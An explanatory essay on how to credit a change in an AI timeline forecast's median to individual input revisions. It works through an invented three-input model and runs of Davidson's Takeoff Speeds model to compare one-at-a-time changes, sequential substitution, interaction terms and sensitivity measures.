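# Attributing a Change in an AI Timeline Forecast's Median to Individual Input Revisions

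## What it means to credit a median shift to an input

An AI timeline forecast estimates when AI systems will reach a stated milestone, such as the ability to do nearly all the cognitive work that people now do. Some forecasters rely on judgement or on surveys of experts. Others build a timeline model, a quantitative model that outputs a date, or a distribution of dates, for the milestone. Its inputs are quantities such as the yearly growth of computing power, each given as a single number or a probability distribution. When forecasters publish a new edition, they often replace several input values. Each replacement is an input revision. The headline figure, usually a median date, then moves, and readers want to know which revision moved it.

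Forecasters and their critics often credit a shift in a median to particular inputs. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave four reasons why Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A reader who doubts one of them would want to know how much of the shift to reverse. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast put its milestone around 2050. The Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concluded that correcting a single input, the pace of algorithmic progress, would have brought that forecast very close to current estimates. Such claims depend on some way of dividing credit among inputs, whether or not the author names one.

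### How a compute-based model arrives at a date

Many timeline models treat computation, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), as the main bottleneck on AI. According to a guide to Cotra's report by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, Cotra split the forecast into two questions: how much computation it would take to train the forecast AI with 2020 algorithms, and when a developer could afford it.

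Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computation, so forecasters use effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If new methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a tenth, each FLOP counts as ten. The amounts are so large that forecasters usually work in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude.

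Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, writes the effective compute of the largest training run as the product of software quality, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent, so the growth rates of these factors add. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that physical compute in the largest runs has grown about 4× a year (0.6 orders of magnitude) over the last decade, and effective compute about 10× a year (one order of magnitude), which it describes as a conservative estimate.

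The date then follows from dividing the distance still to cover by the speed. In a toy version of his model, Davidson takes a gap of 4 orders of magnitude between AI that could automate a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, divides it by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, and gets 8 years. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra and Davidson assumed effective compute would grow about 3.6× a year, while later measurements gave 10.7×. The blog puts the gap Cotra had to cross at twelve orders of magnitude, and changing only the growth rate from the assumed value to the measured one cuts the time to cross it from about 22 years to about 12.

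The distance is much harder to estimate than the speed. Cotra estimated it from biology, and her separate estimates had medians ranging from about 10^28 FLOP, for the computation a human brain performs on the way to adulthood, to about 10^41, for all the computation nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead extrapolates a benchmark, the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete, to estimate how much effective compute full automation of coding would require. Newer models also let AI speed up the research that improves AI, so growth accelerates. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, this feedback cuts the time needed to cover the distance from about 12 years to about 5. It also adds more inputs, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that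 the ones governing the automation of research are highly uncertain and dominate the result.

*GATE* (2025), a paper on an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges that effective compute is a simplification. This measure treats gains from algorithms as a multiplier that doesn't depend on scale. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* describes an experiment in which the advantage of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, over the older LSTM design grew from 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP to 26× at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds at the scale of real training runs, which are millions of times larger, some of what forecasters enter as algorithmic progress happens only because computation grew too. The line between the two inputs is already partly a convention before anyone divides credit between them.

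### From one date to a distribution of dates

Nobody knows the inputs exactly, so most forecasters give each one a probability distribution and run simulations. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* (2023) is a good example because its full procedure is public. It forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution if widely deployed.

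For each run, the program draws one value for every uncertain input, including the effective compute that transformative AI requires, the growth of spending on training, the largest share of world output that a training run could absorb, and the pace of algorithmic progress. It then steps forward a year at a time, multiplying each year's spending by FLOP per dollar and by algorithmic efficiency. The run's date is the first year in which this product exceeds the compute requirement. The program repeats this many times with fresh draws, and the model's probability that transformative AI arrives by a given year is the share of runs dated that year or earlier.

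With the default settings, the probability of reaching the milestone was 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. A tenth of the runs reached it by 2025 and nine tenths by 2084. The simulated median, the date by which half of the runs had reached it, was 2029.

Forecasters like the median partly because they can calculate it even when some runs never produce an arrival date. About 9% of Epoch AI's runs had not reached transformative AI by 2100. Averaging the dates would require inventing an arrival year for each of those runs, while finding the median requires knowing only that they fall after it. A median-input run, which is a single run with every input set to its own median, takes less computation, but its date may differ from the simulated median.

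### Old inputs, new inputs and the runs between them

In October 2023 Epoch AI changed two of this model's inputs on the same day, the growth of spending on training and the rate of algorithmic progress. The 80% range for algorithmic progress went from 0.21–0.65 orders of magnitude a year to 0.244–0.775. The model's change log records the old ranges but not how far either revision moved the median.

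The total shift is the difference between the model's median with the old inputs and its median with the revised ones. To divide that shift among the inputs, the analyst must also do mixed runs, in which some inputs take their revised values and the rest keep their old ones. Epoch AI's revision has two possible mixed runs, one with the new spending growth and the old algorithmic rate, and one with the old spending growth and the new algorithmic rate.

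Each input can take its old or new value, so n revised inputs give 2^n possible runs, including the all-old and all-new ones. Ten revised inputs give 1,024 runs, and Epoch AI's model has more than ten uncertain inputs.

If the model is a simulation, chance alone will make the medians of any two of these runs differ a little. Analysts can reduce this problem by using the same random draws in both runs, a technique called common random numbers, so that less of the difference comes from chance and more from the inputs.

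A mixed run, which uses the revised values of some inputs and the old values of others, may describe a combination of beliefs that no forecaster ever held. For example, the same new evidence might have led a forecaster both to raise the algorithmic rate and to lower the requirement. The model can be run with only one of those changes, but that doesn't make the combination a sensible forecast.

### An invented example with three inputs

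The problem is easiest to see in a model small enough to work by hand. The model below and its numbers are invented. It has three inputs, where D is the number of orders of magnitude of effective compute still needed, c is the yearly growth from compute (both hardware and spending), and a is the yearly growth from algorithms. Both growth rates are in orders of magnitude.

Years to arrival = D / (c + a)

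The old inputs are D = 12, c = 0.4 and a = 0.2. Growth is 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, so arrival is 20 years away. The new inputs are D = 9, c = 0.5 and a = 0.4. Growth is now 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, so arrival is 10 years away. Together, the revisions bring the date forward by 10 years.

The numbers are invented but plausible. An algorithmic rate of 0.2 means that efficiency doubles about every 18 months, and a rate of 0.4 means that it doubles about every nine. *GATE* cites a 2020 estimate of 16 months, by Hernandez and Brown, and a more uncertain 2022 estimate centred on 9 months, by Erdil and Besiroglu. Forecasters also publish models about as small as this one. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses three inputs to forecast when coding will be automated: how much AI speeds up programmers today (2×), how long the gain above 1× takes to double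 (5 months), and the speed-up at which coding counts as automated (20×). The gain must double about four and a quarter times to reach that level, which takes about 21 months and led to a forecast of May 2028.

The invented model has no random draws, so each run gives one date, which stands in for the median. These are its eight runs:

| Inputs revised | D | c | a | Years to arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
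| None | 12 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 20 |
| D | 9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 15 |
| c | 12 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 17.14 |
| a | 12 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 15 |
| D and c | 9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 12.86 |
| D and a | 9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 11.25 |
| c and a | 12 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 13.33 |
| All three | 9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 10 |

The six rows between the first and the last are the mixed runs.

The effect of a revision in this table depends on which others are already in place. Together, the two growth rates rise from 0.6 to 0.9 orders of magnitude per year, which cuts the time per order of magnitude from 1.67 years to 1.11. This saves 6.67 years if twelve orders of magnitude remain but only 5 if nine remain, because the saving of 0.56 years applies to three fewer orders of magnitude.

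The years credited to the distance revision likewise depend on the growth rate. Cutting the distance from 12 to 9 orders of magnitude saves 5 years at the old rate and 3.33 at the new one. Starting from the old forecast, the growth revision alone saves 6.67 years and the distance revision alone saves 5, for a total of 11.67, but the two together moved the date by only 10. The 1.67-year difference between the sum of the separate shifts and the joint shift is called the interaction. It arises because both revisions save time on the same three orders of magnitude, so the separate figures count 1.67 years twice.

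The effects of the two growth rates also overlap. Raising c alone saves 2.86 years and raising a alone saves 5, but raising both saves 6.67 rather than their sum of 7.86. Total growth is the sum of c and a, so compute supplied 0.1 of the 0.3 increase and algorithms supplied 0.2. The years saved can't be split the same way because the model divides by total growth. Going from 0.6 to 0.7 shortens the time by more than going from 0.8 to 0.9 does, so the years saved by compute's extra 0.1 depend on whether the algorithmic gain is already included.

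### What a breakdown should deliver

A reader who sees "10 years earlier" next to three inputs will probably expect three numbers that sum to 10. It is reasonable to require that the credits add up to the total shift and that they not depend on arbitrary choices, such as the order in which the forecasters listed the inputs. Each credit should also correspond to a clear what-if question, such as how far the median would have moved if the forecasters had revised only the algorithmic rate. In the table, that revision alone moves the median from 20 years to 15.

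When inputs do not interact, one set of numbers meets all three demands. When they do, the analyst has to give up at least one demand, and the common methods differ mainly in which. The one-at-a-time change is the shift in the median when a single input is revised and all others are held fixed. It answers a what-if question exactly, but in the invented example the changes do not sum to the total shift. Sequential substitution replaces old inputs with new ones in a chosen order and credits each with the shift at its step. Those credits always sum to the total, since the steps lead from the old forecast to the new one, but somebody has to choose the order. The Shapley value, from game theory, is an input's average contribution over all possible orders of substitution. Shapley values sum to the total and need no chosen order, but they do not answer the what-if question, because an average over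 six orders of revision does not show what would have happened in any one of them.

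## Changing one input at a time

The most direct way to measure the effect of an input revision is to change that input alone. An analyst can start from the old model and revise one input, or start from the new model and return one input to its old value, leaving the other inputs unchanged. The two methods are useful to different readers.

Adding a revision to the old model shows how far the median would have moved if the forecasters had changed only that input. Someone who wants to know how a new measurement would have changed an old forecast needs this number. Undoing a revision in the new model shows how far the median would move back if the forecasters withdrew only that change, which is what a reader needs if they accept three of Kokotajlo's four reasons for his earlier date but reject the fourth.

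### Both calculations in the invented example

In the invented model, years to arrival equal D / (c + a). The old inputs give 20 years and the new ones give 10. To add the revision of D, the analyst changes D from 12 to 9 in the old model and keeps growth (c + a) at 0.6, which gives 15 years. To undo it, the analyst changes D back to 12 in the new model and keeps growth at 0.9, which gives 13.33 years. The analyst repeats both steps for c and a to complete the table.

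| Input | Added to the old model | Undone in the new model |
|---|---|---|
| D | 20 to 15 (5 years earlier) | 10 to 13.33 (3.33 years later) |
| c | 20 to 17.14 (2.86 years earlier) | 10 to 11.25 (1.25 years later) |
| a | 20 to 15 (5 years earlier) | 10 to 12.86 (2.86 years later) |
| Sum | 12.86 years | 7.44 years |

The total shift in the median is 10 years. The effects of adding each revision alone to the old model sum to 2.86 years more than that, and the effects of undoing each one alone in the new model sum to 2.56 years less. Undoing a revision has a smaller effect because the other two are already in place, which leaves fewer years for the last one to remove. The ranking also changes. D and a have equal effects when added to the old model, but D has a larger effect than a when each is undone in the new one.

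The separate changes don't always sum to more than the total shift. Suppose the forecasters had raised D from 12 to 15 while making the same changes to growth. Raising D alone delays arrival by 5 years, and faster growth alone brings it forward by 6.67, so the separate changes sum to 1.67 years earlier. The full revision brings arrival forward by 3.33 years, because faster growth saves more time when D is larger. A report that expressed the effect of growth alone as a percentage would attribute 200% of the total shift to growth.

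The two calculations can also disagree completely, with one attributing the whole change to each revision and the other attributing none of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early critic of Cotra's forecast, argued that AI would arrive sooner than she expected, either because deep learning would produce it quickly or because somebody would invent a new method first. A simple model of that argument takes the earlier of two dates, one for each route. If both dates start at 2050 and the forecaster moves both to 2030, adding either revision to the old model brings arrival forward by 20 years. Undoing either one in the new model changes nothing, because the other date is still 2030.

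With ten revised inputs, either calculation takes 12 runs, including the all-old and all-new runs, and both together take 22. Running every combination of old and new inputs would take 1,024.

### Four runs of the Takeoff Speeds model

A 2025 update of Davidson's Takeoff Speeds model includes the mixed runs that both calculations need. Davidson's report, which Open Philanthropy published, simulates AI progress with a semi-endogenous growth model, in which progress depends on growing research effort. The update's milestone is full economic automation, which AI reaches when it could profitably do any task that people were paid to do in 2020, after at most a year of adjusting tools and workflows.

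The update revised two inputs. It raised the growth rate of effective compute, which the original settings implied was about 2.5× a year, to the roughly 12× implied by newer data from Epoch AI. It also lowered the compute requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. The lower figure starts from estimates that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and that developers had trained them with about 10^27 effective FLOP. It then extrapolates upwards using Davidson's model, which puts about six orders of magnitude between AI that can automate 1% of tasks and AI that can automate all of them.

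| Inputs revised | Full economic automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Growth | Late 2034 |
| Compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Faster growth alone brings the date forward by about 5 years, and the lower requirement alone by about 8. Those add up to 13 years, but both revisions together bring it forward by only about 11. The dates are too coarse to determine the exact size of the overlap. It could be about one to three years, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

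Undoing the revisions one at a time gives smaller figures. Restoring only the old growth rates to the new model moves the date from late 2028 to 2032, about 3 years later. Restoring only the old requirement moves it to late 2034, about 6 years later. These delays sum to 9 years, about two years less than the joint shift. The author credited growth with about half of the change, which holds only if the growth revision is made first.

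Each of the four dates comes from a single run with one best-guess value for each revised input, and is not a simulated median. The runs used an interactive version of the model, which Epoch AI built and Davidson introduced in his post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Astral Codex Ten gives 2043 as the median of Davidson's original forecast, three years later than the original run in the table. The difference between a best-guess run and a median could explain that gap, though the two figures may also come from slightly different settings.

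The update's headline date of about 2030 is the average of three scenarios, which the author calculated in spreadsheets after finding the interactive model awkward for fine adjustments. The central scenario gave 2027–28, the aggressive one 2026 and the conservative one 2035. The central and conservative scenarios included a slowdown in compute growth, and all three left out the model's feedback from AI to research until about a year before full automation. The four runs can explain the move from 2040 to late 2028, but dividing the move from 2040 to 2030 between the two revisions would mean comparing a run of one model with an average from another.

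### What counts as one input, and what stays fixed

The growth revision in those runs changed nine settings at once. It raised the yearly growth in the share of the world's AI-capable computing that goes to training from about 55% to 150%. It also raised the growth of capital, labour and compute in hardware research from 1% to 14% a year, and the growth of labour and compute in software research from about 18% to 140% a year. The model turns each doubling of software research into 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so 2.4× as much research each year multiplies efficiency by 2.4^1.25, or about 3, which matches Epoch AI's estimate.

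Because the author changed all nine together, the four runs can't separate the effect of hardware from that of algorithms. That would take more mixed runs. The author tried a few settings separately and found that some barely mattered. One sets how fast semiconductor spending grows after investors recognise AI's potential. Raising it from 19% to 40% a year brought the period of rapid automation forward by only about four months.

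Inputs that nobody revised also affect the result. The model lets training use at most 10% of the relevant computing, and with the original settings this ceiling limits the growth of physical compute to about 25% a year after about 2029. Faster growth reaches the ceiling sooner, which probably explains why a large increase in the growth rate moved the forecast only 5 years earlier. In the runs with faster growth, cutting the requirement by 3.7 orders of magnitude moved the forecast about 6 years earlier. That is roughly 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 1.1 for steady growth of 12× a year. With a higher ceiling, the growth revision would have moved the forecast further.

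Both revisions also depend on the rate of algorithmic progress. To express the compute behind 2024 systems in terms of 2022 algorithms, the author multiplied it by recent algorithmic gains, at Epoch AI's rate of about 3× a year, and used the result in setting the new requirement. The run with only the requirement revised therefore combines a requirement that assumes fast algorithmic progress with a simulation that assumes slow progress. If the author had also used the old rate of about 1.2× a year in the conversion, the requirement would have been roughly ten times lower and the date earlier than 2032.

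The same change to one input can move the forecast earlier or later, depending on what is held fixed. One input is the size of the gap between slight and full automation. In the interactive model, the requirement for full automation is a separate input. Shrinking the gap while holding that requirement fixed delays the point at which AI can do some of the work, so AI contributes less to research along the way and full automation arrives later. The spreadsheets instead hold today's level of automation fixed, so a smaller gap brings full automation closer. Because the three quantities are linked, an analyst who changes the gap has to let one of the others change too, and should report which.

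### Testing two claims about Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, made two claims in 2026 about the effect of changing one input. He wrote that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, and that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's 2020 forecast very close to current estimates.

Alexander's source for the new numbers is a 2025 assessment of Davidson's model by John Crox. This is very probably the update described above, since the year, model, data and date of 2030 all match. The growth figures differ slightly (10.7× a year for Alexander and about 12× in the update), but both come from Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's separate estimates for spending (2.6× a year) and hardware efficiency (35% a year) multiply to about 3.5×, while its headline figure for training compute is 4.6×. Alexander's total uses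 3.6× for compute and 3× for algorithms. The update rounds compute growth to about 4×, which gives 12×. The baselines differ more, at 3.6× for Alexander and 2.5× in the update, and the reason is unclear.

If the two works are the same, the claim about Davidson's model overstates the effect of Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's growth figures alone moved the model's forecast to late 2034. The forecast reached 2030 or earlier only with the lower compute requirement as well, which rests on the author's estimate of how much AI research current systems could automate. The author considered the compute revision the more debatable of the two.

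The claim about Cotra's forecast is harder to test, because the four runs use Davidson's model and combine algorithms with hardware. Dividing Cotra's twelve orders of magnitude by constant growth, as before, gives a rough check. Alexander puts algorithmic progress at 1.3× a year in the old forecasts and 3× in the data, so an analyst can correct algorithms and compute separately:

| Growth rates corrected | Total growth per year | Years to cross |
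|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6× | 21.6 |
| Algorithms | 8.3× | 13.1 |
| Compute | 4.6× | 18.0 |
| Both | 10.7× | 11.7 |

Correcting algorithms alone removes 8.5 of the 9.9 years of error, so by this arithmetic Alexander is right about the hypothetical he poses. But this doesn't mean algorithms account for 86% of the error, because undoing the algorithmic correction after making both corrections adds back only 6.3 years, or 64%.

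The arithmetic is also too simple to represent Cotra's model. Counting 21.6 years from 2020 gives about 2042, whereas *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) puts her median at 2050. Her model must include something that the division leaves out, such as slower growth in later years. Davidson's model, which does include a limit on growth, gives less support to the claim. All the growth corrections together moved its forecast about 5 years earlier. Algorithmic progress was only one of them, so correcting it alone would presumably have had a smaller effect. Even late 2034 is well after the 2030 that Alexander treats as typical, though it falls within the range he gives for current estimates, from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

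Alexander makes a similar argument about Cotra's estimates of the distance. She averaged several biological comparisons, and he notes that keeping only the most plausible one, based on the human brain, barely changes her forecast. This is because the highest and lowest comparisons roughly cancel out. It doesn't show that the distance is unimportant, since in the Takeoff Speeds runs, lowering the requirement by nearly four orders of magnitude saved more time than faster growth did. The effect of changing one input depends on how far the forecasters moved it as well as on how sensitive the model is to it.

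### Reporting interactions as separate items

The separate changes don't add up to the total because the inputs interact, and an analyst can list the interaction next to them. In the Takeoff Speeds runs, the growth revision alone shifts the median by −5 years, where minus means earlier. The requirement revision alone shifts it by −8 and the two together by −11, so the overlap is about +2 years. An honest summary of that update would list the overlap along with the two separate shifts.

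With three inputs, the analyst calculates an interaction for each pair in the same way. Revising D and c together in the invented example moves the date from 20 years to 12.86, a shift of −7.14. Subtracting the separate shifts of −5 for D and −2.86 for c leaves an interaction of +0.71. The three-way interaction is the full shift minus every separate shift and every pairwise interaction. This procedure is the inclusion–exclusion principle, which mathematicians use to count overlapping sets without double counting.

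| Item | Years |
|---|---|
| D alone | −5.00 |
| c alone | −2.86 |
| a alone | −5.00 |
| D with c | +0.71 |
| D with a | +1.25 |
| c with a | +1.19 |
| D, c and a together | −0.30 |
| Total (before rounding) | −10.00 |

The pairwise interactions are positive because the two revisions in each pair remove some of the same years from the forecast. These interactions total 3.15 years, slightly more than the 2.86 years by which the separate changes overshoot the combined change, and the three-way interaction offsets the difference.

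Emanuele Borgonovo's finite change sensitivity indices formalise this kind of list. *Global Sensitivity and Domain-Selective Testing for Functional-Valued Responses* (2020), which applies them to models of climate and the economy, likens the breakdown to the analysis of a factorial experiment, in which researchers test every combination of several treatments. An input's first-order index is the change it causes alone. Its total-order index adds every interaction it takes part in. For D, the total is −5 + 0.71 + 1.25 − 0.30, or −3.33 apart from rounding, which is the shift the analyst finds by undoing D in the new model. The two one-at-a-time calculations therefore give the first-order and total-order indices, which differ only by the interactions.

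A full list leaves nothing out, but it gets long. Three inputs give 7 items and ten give 1,023. A workable compromise for ten inputs is to report the ten separate changes, the 45 pairwise interactions and one remainder for everything else, which takes 57 runs. Many of the pairwise interactions will probably be close to zero, and the analyst can group those. The list still doesn't give a single number for each input. That requires a rule for splitting the interactions among the inputs, which Shapley values provide.

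### Tornado diagrams and other measures of sensitivity

Modellers often publish another kind of one-at-a-time result, the tornado diagram. They choose a low and a high value for each input, often the 10th and 90th percentiles of its distribution, and run the model at both values while holding the other inputs at their central values. They then draw a bar between the two results for each input and sort the bars with the widest at the top, which gives the chart its funnel shape.

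A tornado diagram shows which uncertainties matter most to a forecast. It doesn't show what moved the forecast between two editions. Suppose that, before the revision, the modeller in the invented example had considered D plausible between 8 and 16, c between 0.3 and 0.5, and a between 0.15 and 0.25:

| Input | Range | Years to arrival | Width of bar | Change from the actual revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
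| D | 8 to 16 | 13.33 to 26.67 | 13.33 | −5.00 |
| c | 0.3 to 0.5 | 24.00 to 17.14 | 6.86 | −2.86 |
| a | 0.15 to 0.25 | 21.82 to 18.46 | 3.36 | −5.00 |

The algorithmic rate has the narrowest bar, but its revision ties for the largest change because the new value of 0.4 is far outside the range the modeller had considered. Conversely, if the forecasters had left D at 12, it would still have the widest bar but would have contributed nothing to the shift.

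Cotra's forecast had a similar weakness. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticising it for giving inputs such as algorithmic efficiency fixed values instead of distributions. A tornado diagram built from the forecast's distributions would have no bar for such an input. Alexander suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis with distributions might have identified algorithmic progress as crucial, but it would have done so only if Cotra had chosen a wide enough range for the input she had researched least.

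The three scenarios in the Takeoff Speeds update differ in several inputs at once, whereas a tornado diagram varies one input at a time. The aggressive scenario assumes that 2024 systems could automate 10% of AI research tasks, that the gap to full automation is 4.5 orders of magnitude, and that growth doesn't slow down. The conservative scenario assumes 1%, a gap of 8 orders of magnitude, and a severe slowdown. Their forecast dates are nine years apart, which shows how far the inputs can move the forecast together, but dividing those nine years among the inputs would take more runs.

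Variance-based methods vary all inputs at once, whereas a tornado diagram relies on fixed central values. Their usual measures, Sobol' indices, divide the variance of a model's output among its inputs. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) explains that an input whose total effect exceeds its main effect takes part in interactions, although the total doesn't show which ones. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) calculates the interaction between two inputs by subtracting each input's own index from the pair's index. The list of separate items uses the same subtraction, but on the shift between two forecasts instead of the spread of possible dates. Two inputs that push the date in opposite directions can have the same Sobol' index, so the index can't show which of them brought a median forward.

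## Replacing inputs in sequence, and why the order matters

The effects of changing inputs one at a time don't add up to the total change in the median because each change starts from the same forecast, so two revisions that save the same years both get credit for them. Sequential substitution starts each step where the last one ended. The analyst puts the revised inputs in some order, replaces the first in the old model, and runs it. The analyst then replaces the second, keeping the first at its new value, and continues until every input is revised. Each input's credit is the change in the median at its step.

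Let M₀ be the old median and Mₖ the median after k replacements. The credit for the kth input is Mₖ − Mₖ₋₁, and with n inputs the credits sum to

(M₁ − M₀) + (M₂ − M₁) + … + (Mₙ − Mₙ₋₁) = Mₙ − M₀

The changes in the median form a telescoping sum, in which each intermediate median is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The method also takes little compute, since ten inputs need only 11 runs.

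### Why a tidy chart proves little

Analysts usually show the result as a waterfall chart, in which each credit is a floating bar that begins where the previous bar ended. The bars always lead exactly from the old median to the new one, because the intermediate medians cancel when the credits are added, whether or not those medians are right. Readers can easily mistake this exact fit for evidence that the analyst has measured each contribution precisely.

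In the invented model, where years to arrival equal D / (c + a), revising the distance D lowers the forecast from 20 years to 15, and then revising both growth rates together lowers it to 10. If the analyst misreads the middle run as 13, the credits become −7 and −3 instead of −5 and −5, but they still sum to −10, so the sum doesn't reveal the error. Changing each input alone from the original forecast leaves a visible gap between the summed changes and the total, which shows that the inputs interact. A waterfall chart includes the interaction in its bars, so no gap appears.

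Economists have the same problem when they divide a change among the factors behind it. In *Structural Decomposition Techniques*, Dietzenbacher and Los (1998) examined a popular shortcut that holds the other factors midway between their old and new values. It left almost none of the change unexplained, but they argued that it only concealed how much the results depended on the choice of method.

### The same runs in a different order

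The four runs of the Takeoff Speeds model from the 2025 update are enough to draw two waterfall charts, both starting at 2040 and ending at late 2028. One passes through late 2034, the forecast with only the growth revision, and the other through 2032, the forecast with only the lower compute requirement.

| Order | Credit to growth | Credit to the requirement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth first | −5 years | −6 years | −11 years |
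| Requirement first | −3 years | −8 years | −11 years |

Growth accounts for about 45% of the shift when it is revised first and 27% when it is revised second, because the roughly two years of overlap are counted toward whichever revision comes first. The author's figure of about half fits the first chart, but someone with the same four runs could just as fairly say that growth explains about a quarter.

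Three inputs can go in six orders. These are the credits in the invented model, taken from the eight runs in its table:

| Order | Credit to D | Credit to c | Credit to a |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, c, a | −5.00 | −2.14 | −2.86 |
| D, a, c | −5.00 | −1.25 | −3.75 |
| c, D, a | −4.29 | −2.86 | −2.86 |
| c, a, D | −3.33 | −2.86 | −3.81 |
| a, D, c | −3.75 | −1.25 | −5.00 |
| a, c, D | −3.33 | −1.67 | −5.00 |

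Every row sums to −10 apart from rounding. The algorithmic rate a accounts for 5 years of the shift if it is replaced first and 2.86 if it is replaced last. Both shares, 50% and 29%, are correct, and they match the one-at-a-time results. The first measures the effect of adding the revision to the old model, and the second measures the effect of undoing it in the new one. The order also determines which input looks most important. The distance accounts for more of the shift than the algorithmic rate in the three rows where it is replaced earlier, and less in the other three.

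In some models, the order determines which revision gets credit for the entire change. In the two-route model of Yudkowsky's argument, where both dates move from 2050 to 2030, the first revision gets all 20 years. If the milestone instead needed both routes to succeed, it would arrive at the later of the two dates, and the second revision would get all 20 years.

### When the order makes no difference

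Biewen (2012), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, proved that the credits are the same in every order if and only if all the interactions are zero. An input replaced first is credited with its one-at-a-time change. If the order makes no difference, its credit must equal that change in every position, including second, so no pair of inputs can interact. The same reasoning extends to groups of three or more. Conversely, if nothing interacts, each input's credit equals its one-at-a-time change in every order.

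The proof gives analysts a quick test for whether order matters. If any input's step in a sequence differs from the change in the median from revising that input alone, another order would have given different credits.

Biewen also argued that if two people can achieve something only by working together, it makes no sense to ask what percentage each contributed. In one of his examples, taken from the economists Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo, part of the effect of a change in union membership on wages appears only because employment also shifts towards or away from heavily unionised industries, so nobody can fully separate the two. He concluded that analysts should report interactions separately, which doesn't help someone who has to give one number per input.

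Biewen's own data show how much can depend on the order. He divided the rise in German income inequality between 1999/2000 and 2005/2006 among changes in what the labour market paid, changes in the tax system and everything else. Depending on the order, the labour market's share ranged from 22% to 35% and the tax system's from 13% to 28%. The two overlapped because the labour market changes pushed more people down to incomes on which they paid no tax, so the tax changes then affected fewer people.

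### The largest and smallest credits can come in the middle

An analyst who doesn't want to run every combination might calculate an input's credit once with that input revised first and once with it revised last, then report the two results as a range. This works in the invented model, where the credit for algorithms is 5 years in first place, 3.75 or 3.81 in the middle and 2.86 in last place. The credit falls with each later position because each of the other revisions overlaps with the algorithms revision.

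Testing an input only in the first and last positions can hide the effect of order when some revisions overlap with the input and others reinforce it. Suppose revising input X moves the median by 5 years on its own, 8 years after revision Y, 2 years after revision Z, and 5 years after both. The effects of Y and Z on X's contribution cancel, so the analyst would get 5 years in both the first and the last position and might conclude that the order doesn't matter, when X's contribution ranges from 2 to 8 years.

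The invented model behaves this way if the forecasters raise the distance from 12 to 15 orders of magnitude instead of cutting it to 9. The higher algorithmic rate then moves the median 5 years earlier if it is applied first and 4.76 years earlier if it is applied last. Applied after the distance revision alone, it moves the median 6.25 years earlier, because the faster progress applies over a longer distance. Applied after the compute revision alone, it moves the median 3.81 years earlier. The first and last results differ by about a quarter of a year, but the range across all orders is about ten times wider.

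Timeline revisions often move the median in opposite directions, so this matters in practice. Finding the full range of credit that one of ten inputs can receive requires calculating its credit after every possible combination of the other nine, which takes all 1,024 runs. The same runs cover all of the more than 3.6 million possible orders of the ten inputs.

### Reasons for choosing an order

An analyst who publishes one sequence needs a reason for choosing it. Several reasons are common, and each depends on what the analyst assumes readers want to know.

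Chronological order replaces inputs in the order in which the forecasters revised them. Each intermediate run is then a forecast that somebody could have held at the time, and the chart shows the forecast's history. This requires each revision to have its own date. Epoch AI changed spending growth and algorithmic progress in its model on the same day, so the dates don't determine which to replace first. When revisions overlap, chronological order also attributes more of the change to the evidence that arrived first, even if the later evidence would have moved the forecast just as far had it come first.

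Another option is to follow the order of the model's calculation and replace upstream inputs first, for example spending before the training compute it buys. This assumes that the inputs form a chain, but in the invented model c and a enter the same sum, so neither is upstream of the other. The rule is more convincing when the forecasters derived one new value from another. The lower requirement in the Takeoff Speeds update already assumes fast algorithmic progress, so replacing the requirement first pairs it with a simulation that assumes slow progress. Replacing growth first avoids that mismatch, which is a good reason to prefer the −5 and −6 split.

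Dietzenbacher and Los took up this problem in a later paper, *Structural Decomposition Analyses with Dependent Determinants*. In the economic accounts they studied, a sector's purchases and its value added, each measured per unit of output, must sum to one, so a step that changes one and holds the other fixed describes an impossible economy. They proposed treating the linked factors as one and dividing that factor's credit in a second stage. This also reduces the number of orders, from 24 to 12 when there are four factors and two of them are linked.

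Putting the best-supported revisions first and the most debatable last serves a sceptical reader better, because the forecast before the last step is the one they should hold if they reject the last revision. In the Takeoff Speeds update, that means revising growth first, so that anyone who rejects the more debatable new requirement can stop at late 2034. The rule assumes that readers agree on how good the evidence is. When revisions overlap, it also gives the contested input the least credit it could get in any order, which can make the forecast seem to rest on firmer evidence than it does.

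Putting the largest revision first is popular because it makes a readable chart. It requires measuring the revisions' sizes beforehand, usually by changing one input at a time. In the invented model, the revisions to D and a tie at 5 years on that measure, so it can't determine which goes first. This order also widens the measured differences between revisions. In the Takeoff Speeds runs, the requirement is the larger revision, and putting it first gives a split of 8 years to 3, while the opposite order gives 6 to 5.

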